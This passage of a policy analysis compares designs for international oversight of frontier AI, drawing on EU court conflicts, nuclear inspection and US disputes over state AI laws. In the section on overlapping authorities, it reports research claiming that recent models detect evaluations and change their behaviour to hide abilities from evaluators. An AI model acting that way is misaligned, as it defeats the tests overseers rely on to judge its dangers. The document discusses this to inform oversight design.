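The Secretary-General can propose a deadline but cannot impose one. If the result were a treaty, it would bind the states that ratified it, while a General Assembly resolution would normally be only a recommendation. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

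A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The Council of Europe took about five years to prepare its convention, which still lacks four ratifications two years after it opened for signature. By November 2027, governments could probably agree on a declaration or a small body to collect incident reports, and leave binding duties for later.

### Certifying whole countries

Two older proposals address enforcement more directly. The first, from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Robert Trager and colleagues, is an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators enforced them. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

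The idea comes from fields such as aviation, where an international organisation audits how well states supervise air safety. The United States also assesses other countries against international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the US. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper, now chairs the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office.

This approach leaves the supervision of developers to domestic regulators, so inspectors from rival countries would not need to examine every AI model. It also gives countries a reason to join. But an EU member state could not sensibly seek a certificate for frontier models by itself, because the Commission supervises those models. The organisation would have to certify the Union as a whole, and if it found the AI Office too weak, all 27 countries would lose access to the markets of the organisation's other members.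 The EU would surely want a right of appeal before accepting that risk.

The proposal's greatest difficulty in 2026 is the American position. If the United States did not join, members would have to ban products that rely on American models, which many of their own companies use. Few governments would do that to enforce a safety standard. The bans might also breach world trade rules unless they qualified for the exceptions for health or security.

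### An inspectorate for AI

The other model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI inspectorate would look for large training runs, which need many specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records showing how they had produced it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly gather a large number.

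The IAEA's powers depend on consent. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the five states it recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. An AI inspectorate could not start by giving that choice to the countries with the most advanced AI developers, because those are the countries it would most need to inspect.

If a state breaks its obligations, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council. This had mixed results with North Korea, which the board reported in 1993 for refusing an inspection. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council would be even less likely to act against the United States or China over AI, since either could veto the decision.

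The nuclear system offers a precedent for relations with a regional regulator. The EU's nuclear community, Euratom, has its own inspectors. Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA takes their work into account but also makes independent checks. Arbitrators can settle most disputes over the agreement's meaning, but not disputes over the IAEA board's findings about possible diversion of nuclear material. An AI inspectorate could similarly repeat some of the AI Office's tests instead of all of them. Their agreement would have to provide for disagreements about what a test showed.

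### Reaching countries that stay outside

The table compares the arrangements. Several entries remain open because governments have not yet decided them.

| Arrangement | Can it bind? | Who reviews its decisions? | What if a state or the AI Office disagrees? | Can it act against a non-member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Yes, the parties, once in force | No court; the Conference only makes recommendations | The parties negotiate | No |
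| Institution in the Finnish and Norwegian call | Undecided | Undecided | It could convene states | Undecided |
| Technology Stability Board | Not if it follows the financial model | Courts review laws that adopt its standards | A member could block or decline a standard | Only through its members' laws |
| Paris Call | No | Nobody | A signatory can ignore it | No |
| UN framework | Depends on its legal form | Undecided | Undecided | Only if the Security Council acts |
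| Certification of countries | Yes, if members accept the duty by treaty | The treaty would need an appeal body | The country or the EU may lose its certificate | Yes, through trade restrictions |
| Inspectorate | Yes, states that accept inspection | Arbitrators, if it follows the Euratom agreement | Arbitration or a report to the Security Council | Mainly through the Security Council |

The EU already has more power over an American developer than most of these bodies would have, because the Commission can order a model off the European market. A global body without the United States would therefore depend on regulators like the AI Office to act on its findings. The Office would have to reach its own decision and support it with evidence that could satisfy the EU courts, as *Kadi* requires.

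Member countries cannot use market access to regulate a model that a developer in a non-member country uses only internally. Restrictions on chip sales might slow the next training run, but they would not affect a model that already exists. Other countries would need the cooperation of the developer's home government to inspect that model or have it shut down.

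## What the cases show about designs for frontier AI oversight

If governments create a global AI body, it will eventually ask for something that a national court rejects. The table compares how earlier conflicts of that kind went. Times run from the ruling or measure that began each dispute to the decision that ended it.

| Case | Type of conflict | Did a national court ask the Court of Justice first? | Time to settlement | Who gave way |
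|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solange* | Rights | Yes | 12 years | Both courts, in stages |
| *Taricco* | Rights | Yes, and a second time before refusing | 2 years 9 months | Mostly the Court of Justice |
| *Ajos* | Power of judges | Yes, but the question left out the decisive argument | The courts never settled it | Nobody; the Danish ruling stood |
| *Weiss* | Power, mixed with a technical judgment | Yes, but not again before refusing | 19 months | The European Central Bank and the German government; neither court |
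| Poland | Power and judicial independence | No | Unsettled after five years | The Polish government, but not the Tribunal |
| Phone records, France | Rights against security | Yes, but not about sharing data with the police | 4 years 4 months; a 2022 ruling reopened part of it | Each side in part |
| Phone records, Belgium | Rights against security | Yes | 4 years 4 months | Mostly the Belgian court |
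| *Kadi* | Rights | No way to put a question to the UN existed | Almost 12 years | The UN, which took him off its list |
| *Bosphorus* | Rights | Yes | 12 years | The Strasbourg court, which deferred |

Asking the Court of Justice before acting seems to help a national court most when the question includes its real objection. The Danish, German and French judges each acted on an argument that the Court of Justice had not had a proper chance to answer. The Italian judges included their objection in their question and got most of what they wanted. This is only one success, however, and the Belgian court asked just as openly but got much less.

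In three of the nine cases, the dispute eased because a government or an agency acted while the judges kept their positions. The European Central Bank released documents, the UN removed a name, and the German government made promises that it could not strictly keep. A good design should therefore give the regulator a way to end a dispute without either court having to change its position.

The table is a poor guide to how often courts clash, because these cases are famous for having gone badly. National courts sent the Court of Justice of the European Union 580 questions in 2025, 81 of them about consumer protection, according to its *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. National judges normally apply the answer, and few people outside the case notice. The table also contains no dispute that was purely about technical risk, although *Weiss* came closest.

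### Five designs

The record suggests five ways to organise the relationship between the layers. They are simplified, and a real treaty could combine several of them.

- Fixed ranking: one layer always prevails, and every court below it must apply its rule, even against the national constitution. Primacy, as the Court of Justice describes it, works this way inside the EU.
- Conditional deference: a court declines to review a higher body's decisions as long as that body meets stated conditions, as in *Solange* and *Bosphorus*.
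- Compulsory question: before a national court refuses an obligation, it must send its whole objection to a common court and wait for the answer. It may still refuse afterwards, although EU law now forbids that.
- Reserved list: the treaty names the matters on which national constitutions prevail. The list is closed, so a state can't add to it later without the other parties' consent.
- Provisional restriction: an authority restricts a model at once, and a different body must confirm or lift the restriction by a set date. The AI Act's safeguard procedure does this for products that national authorities supervise.

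Provisional restriction mainly determines what happens during a dispute, while the other designs mostly determine who wins it or what a court must do before it can refuse.

### One withdrawal order and an independent court

Suppose the EU has joined an international AI body. The body's evaluators find that a frontier model crosses a danger threshold in the treaty because it can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The AI Office repeats the main tests, confirms the finding, and orders the developer to withdraw the model from the European market.

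A university hospital in one member state has been using the model to search for cancer drugs. It complains to the national constitutional court, which has independent judges and applies a constitution that protects scientific research. The judges accept that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but object that nobody considered letting approved laboratories keep using it under supervision.

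Under a fixed ranking, the judges must reject the complaint, so the outcome is clear at once. But the hospital loses a useful tool even though its argument was reasonable, and the AI Office never has to reply to that argument. Someone must also decide what ranks first. If the international body does, EU courts must accept its findings without review, which *Kadi* rules out. If EU law does, the EU courts can still review the order. The hospital would find it hard to sue there itself, because EU law lets people challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. In practice, a national judge can ask the Court of Justice whether the order is valid, and primacy would be much harder to accept without that procedure.

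Under conditional deference, the judges check only whether the AI Office met the stated conditions, such as access to the model and a right of appeal. If it did, the court declines the case and the hospital loses here too, unless the court follows *Bosphorus* and lets people show that protection failed in their own case. The benefit of this approach is that an AI Office that knows the conditions has a reason to meet them before it issues any order.

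A compulsory question suits this dispute well on the merits, because the objection is narrow and the AI Office can fix it. The constitutional court asks whether the order must leave room for supervised research. The AI Office also reads the question and could amend the order within weeks, without waiting for judgment. The model stays off the market in the meantime, so a slow answer harms the hospital.

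A reserved list settles the case quickly but may settle it wrongly. If freedom of research is on the list, the national court decides and the hospital keeps the model; otherwise the order stands. Neither outcome depends on how carefully the hospital handles the model, so a careless laboratory would get the same exemption. A pathogen made in the state with the exemption would also spread to states that never agreed to the exemption. Reserved lists make more sense for matters whose effects stay mostly inside one country, such as police use of facial recognition.

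Under provisional restriction, the withdrawal takes effect immediately but lapses after, say, 90 days unless a review panel confirms it. The constitutional court can't suspend the order, but it can send its objection to the panel, which has to answer. The hospital probably goes without the model for some weeks and then gets supervised access. As *Kadi* showed, the panel has to be separate from the officials who issued the order.

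### When the court is captured

Now suppose the interior ministry has been using the same model to monitor the government's opponents. The constitutional court, which the government controls, declares that the withdrawal violates constitutional identity.

Fixed ranking and provisional restriction both work here, because neither lets the court lift the order. Enforcement would also be easier than it was against Poland. The AI Office addresses its order to the developer, which has customers and assets all over Europe and can cut off a model running on its own servers. The Polish dispute involved no such company, so the Commission could only pursue the state. This advantage disappears if the ministry holds its own copy of the model.

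Conditional deference fails if the captured court also decides whether the AI Office has met the conditions, since it will find that the Office has not. A reserved list works a little better. Closing the list stops parliament from adding new entries, but the court can still interpret an existing entry such as "national security" very broadly.

A captured court might skip a compulsory question, as the Polish Tribunal did. The order has to stay in force until the answer comes, because the court would otherwise use questions to delay it. It also helps if every judge in the country can ask. Polish courts sent 63 references to the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, up from 34 in 2021, and only Italian courts sent more. Most of the Polish questions concerned consumer contracts and credit, according to the Court's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), so they are weak evidence of resistance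 to the Tribunal. But ordinary judges kept using the procedure while the Tribunal was attacking the Court of Justice.

Provisional restriction has a different weakness here, because a captured government may also have a captured AI regulator. The regulator could take a chatbot offline shortly before an election, say that the model was dangerous, and restore it afterwards. Limiting such orders to the country's own territory would protect people elsewhere. A review deadline of a few months would be too late for people inside the country, so the treaty would have to let an outside body lift an obviously baseless restriction within days.

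### When the country is outside the EU

Finally, suppose the objecting court is in a country that has joined the international body but not the EU. The AI Office's order has no force there, so the conflict is between the body's finding and the national constitution, and the Court of Justice cannot settle it.

The effect of a fixed ranking would depend on how each country's constitution treats treaties. In the United States, for example, a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Many member states would have to amend their constitutions before the ranking had the same effect everywhere, and few would try.

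Conditional deference is the easiest design to transfer to AI oversight, because a court can adopt it without anyone's permission. A court could also choose the lighter check in *Al-Dulimi* and review decisions only for arbitrariness. But courts in different countries would set different conditions, so the oversight body might satisfy one court's test and fail another's. Model conditions in the treaty would reduce that problem.

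If the treaty requires national courts to refer questions, it needs a body to answer them. It could create a panel that gives opinions to those courts, as two European courts outside the EU system already do. The EFTA Court advises courts in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein on European Economic Area law. Since 2018, the European Court of Human Rights has advised the highest courts of states that accept an optional protocol. These opinions do not bind the court that asked for them, which probably makes governments more willing to allow the questions.

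Diplomats would find a reserved list familiar, since states often attach reservations when they join a treaty. Nearly every government would want national security on the list, so an intelligence service's use of a frontier model could fall completely outside the system.

Provisional restriction works as long as the national government cooperates. None of the five designs reaches a country that has not joined.

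### A recognised final court: the United States

The United States has had a year of conflict over AI law despite having a fixed ranking of laws. Its Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law, and federal courts, with the Supreme Court at the top, decide what the Constitution means. Fixed ranking is attractive as a way to stop such conflicts from starting, but the US case shows that it does not always do so.

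On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and two other agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Agencies were also to explore withholding grants from states that kept regulating AI. California had up to $1.8 billion in broadband money at stake. The order also called for model legislation to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as children's safety and states' own use of AI. States had passed more than 70 AI laws that year, and Congress had twice failed to stop them. Trump used lawsuits and the threat of withholding grants because an executive order can't cancel a state law unless Congress has given the president that power.

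A month later the attorney general, Pam Bondi, set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge these laws (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)). In April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the law forced companies to build a political ideology into their products (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

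The court had not got that far with the original law before Colorado's legislature repealed and replaced it on 14 May, with a new compliance date of 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuit added pressure, although Colorado politicians had been trying to rewrite the law since 2025. Sequeira reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed one (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In October the suit was continuing and enforcement was still suspended, according to Mills (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

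Minnesota had more success in court. Its ban on software that makes fake nude images of people carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and a federal judge refused to block the ban on 31 July and again on 4 September (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had shown no irreparable harm. The Justice Department had supported xAI here too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI appealed the same day. It is also appealing a refusal to block California's law on disclosing training data.

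Congress could settle much of this by statute, and its members have tried. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Illinois had just passed its own frontier safety bill (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee. The bill would require safety frameworks and independent assessments from the largest developers. One co-sponsor, Scott Peters, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards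 and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. In September senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

So a recognised final court has not prevented conflict. It can apply a federal rule but can't create one that Congress hasn't passed, and the dispute is now over what that rule should be and how many state laws it should displace. The hierarchy has still been useful, because the parties knew that Minnesota's ban stayed in force during the appeal, and the losing side went to a higher court. Poland would be better off if its own dispute could be handled this way.

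The American bills also show a danger in a fixed ranking of laws. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, points out that an earlier proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws would have replaced them with "essentially nothing". It wants narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Internationally, a weak global standard that always prevailed would cancel stricter European rules. A treaty that ranks its own rules first should therefore make them a minimum, as the Council of Europe's convention does.

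### Court time and release time

All five designs depend on someone making a decision while it can still have an effect. The table compares how long European procedures take with the pace of releases.

| Procedure or event | Time |
|---|---|
| Reference to the Court of Justice, average in 2025 | 16.9 months |
| Expedited reference, as in *Taricco* | Just over 10 months |
| Urgent reference, mostly for detained people and children | Usually 3 to 5 months |
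| Case in the General Court, average in 2025 | 16 months |
| Appeal from the General Court, average in 2025 | 15.1 months |
| Commission's decision in the AI Act's safeguard procedure | 6 months, or 60 days for a banned practice |
| Ruling on xAI's request to block Minnesota's law | 39 days after xAI sued |
| Gap between new versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 2025 | 2.5 to 3.5 months |

The 2025 averages come from the Court's own statistics and are slightly shorter than in 2024, when a reference took 17.2 months. They cover cases ranging from air passengers' rights to asylum, so a dispute with a large developer over a long technical file could easily take longer. The urgent procedure would not normally help, because it is limited to fields such as asylum, criminal justice and family law. A national court could ask for an expedited reference in an AI case, but ten months is still a long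 time.

Anthropic released versions of Claude Opus in May, August and November 2025. At that pace, a developer would release about five new versions while a national court waited for a preliminary ruling from the EU Court of Justice under the ordinary procedure. If the developer sued in the General Court and then appealed, the case would take about 31 months on average, enough time for roughly ten versions. Smaller changes are more frequent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that developers were already updating their models almost weekly, and argues partly for this reason that law should regulate the company instead of the individual model.

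A slow judgment can still be useful if it settles a point of law. If the Court of Justice decided after 17 months that authorities must consider supervised research when ordering a model's withdrawal, that rule would apply to every later model. A judgment on whether one version was dangerous in March would matter mainly to the parties. It therefore makes sense to send technical questions to an expert panel, which can review test results in weeks, and leave points of law to the courts, which can take longer.

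Withdrawal orders also have to remain effective when the developer updates the model. If an order names only one version, the developer can release a slightly altered one the next day and restart the dispute. The order could instead cover later versions that keep the dangerous ability, and give the developer a right to a quick retest if it says it has removed the problem. The retest needs a deadline too, because a long delay would in effect ban harmless models.

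Temporary court orders can fill some of the gap. The Minnesota judge ruled on the first request to block the ban two days after xAI made it. EU judges can also order interim measures, as the Court of Justice did over Poland's Disciplinary Chamber. That court rarely receives applications for interim measures, with only four in 2025. A developer's challenge to an AI Office decision would normally go to the General Court first, and its judges would have to weigh the model's danger long before they had read the whole file.

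### Which mistakes can be undone

The AI Office can mistakenly withdraw a model that was safe enough or leave a dangerous one on the market. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can restore a safe model the day the order ends. It can also switch off a dangerous model late, but nobody can take back what a user has already learned about making a pathogen. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot stop people from running their own copies.

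That difference favours acting first and reviewing later when the possible harm is severe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, takes a similar position. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, fix thresholds in advance and have a way to roll back or shut down the model.

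Wrongful restrictions also do permanent damage. A small developer may go bankrupt in three months, and a patient may die waiting for a drug that the hospital would have found sooner. Temporary measures also tend to last. The supposedly temporary freeze on Kadi's money lasted over a decade. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. An automatic end date is the simplest protection, because an authority that wants to keep the restriction must then justify it.

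Constitutional rulings may be the hardest decisions to undo, because other courts can keep citing them indefinitely, as they can with the German ruling in *Weiss*. The AI Office can quickly withdraw an order that turns out to be wrong. It therefore makes sense to let the regulator act early and to let the constitutional court refuse only as a last step, after it has asked its question and read the answer. Making the question compulsory ensures this order even when the answer changes nobody's mind.

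Fixed rankings and reserved lists have a different problem. They are judgments about future disputes, written into a treaty that usually cannot be corrected unless every party agrees. Because AI changes every few months, there is good reason to keep both short.

### Several authorities or one

The case for overlapping authority is that if the AI Office misses a dangerous ability, a second body may catch it and act. Rost, drawing on research into systems with many centres of authority, notes that they offer redundancy and room for experiment, and that a single higher tier would reduce both. The European record gives this some support. The Strasbourg court identified the problem with Poland's Tribunal years before the Luxembourg court did, and EU judges gave Kadi the review that the UN did not offer.

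The case for hierarchy is that it gives people one answer and makes it clear whom to blame. A developer can't obey contradictory orders, and if 27 national authorities each had to test a model, the countries with the fewest experts would probably copy someone else's result anyway.

The safety of overlapping oversight depends largely on what each body can do. Ball proposes that private organisations, authorised by the government, certify developers who volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He wants several such organisations to compete because he doubts that one central regulator could adapt quickly enough. But when developers choose their overseer, a company that one organisation finds careless can apply to another, so each extra organisation may give it another chance of approval. Ball includes safeguards against this.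 Overlap is safer where each authority can independently stop a developer, although the mistakes will then mostly be needless restrictions.

Extra authorities also help only if they make different mistakes. If they all rely on the developer's own test results, a second approval adds almost nothing to the first. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which makes the problem worse. A model that hides an ability from one evaluator may hide it from ten who use similar methods. His other paper argues that safeguards which now work independently would start to fail together if AI became far more capable than its overseers, because all of them depend on the overseers being able to understand the AI. That paper is about a superintelligent AI with governing powers, but the argument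 applies in a milder form to evaluators today.

Few countries could currently provide a real second opinion. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had a fairly stable capacity to control how risky models are deployed. Giving overlapping powers to countries without these capacities would add approvals without making scrutiny more thorough.

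On balance, the European evidence supports letting several authorities restrict a model briefly, but having one higher authority decide whether the restriction lasts. A mistaken restriction would then last only weeks, and a developer would never face two contradictory final decisions. The AI Act's safeguard procedure already works roughly this way, but it doesn't cover frontier models.

### What Europe has and the world lacks

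European courts have managed their conflicts under conditions that a global AI body would mostly lack. Any judge in the EU can refer a question to one common court. The nearest global equivalent, the International Court of Justice, decides cases only between states that have accepted its authority, and national judges cannot refer cases to it. A treaty on frontier AI could create a panel to answer questions from national judges, but the states whose courts matter most would have to agree.

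EU law also relies on national judges to apply it day to day. When a government ignores a rule, its own courts can order it to comply, which is hard to resist where judges are independent. An international body usually has to persuade the government directly.

A common legal principle made *Taricco* easier to settle. EU members share a charter of rights and a list of basic values, even if some governments violate them. A body that included the United States, China and the Gulf states would have far fewer shared principles. It could still agree on a few rules of procedure, such as a duty to give reasons and a right to reply, since developers in each country would want that protection against the other countries.

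A party to the Council of Europe's AI convention would also lose very little by leaving it. A state that leaves the EU, by contrast, loses its place in the single market, which is a large part of why governments that quarrel with the Court of Justice usually stay. To keep its members, a global body would need to offer something they would miss, such as access to chips, markets or one another's test results.

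No EU member controls most of what the Union regulates. When Denmark's Supreme Court refused to follow the Court of Justice, the immediate cost was one man's severance pay. Many of the leading frontier developers are American and most of their serious rivals are Chinese, so a refusal by either country would remove a large share of the models from an international body's supervision. The agreement that brings those governments in has to address this risk, because better dialogue between judges can't resolve it.

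European courts also had decades to learn how far they could challenge one another in disputes where little was at stake. Those disputes concerned maize, mushrooms and bananas, and a bad decision meant that someone lost a deposit or an import licence. The first serious conflict over a frontier model might concern a biological weapon. Before it asks a country to withdraw a model, a new body could practise by ruling on smaller matters, such as which tests count as comparable or whether a developer reported an incident on time.
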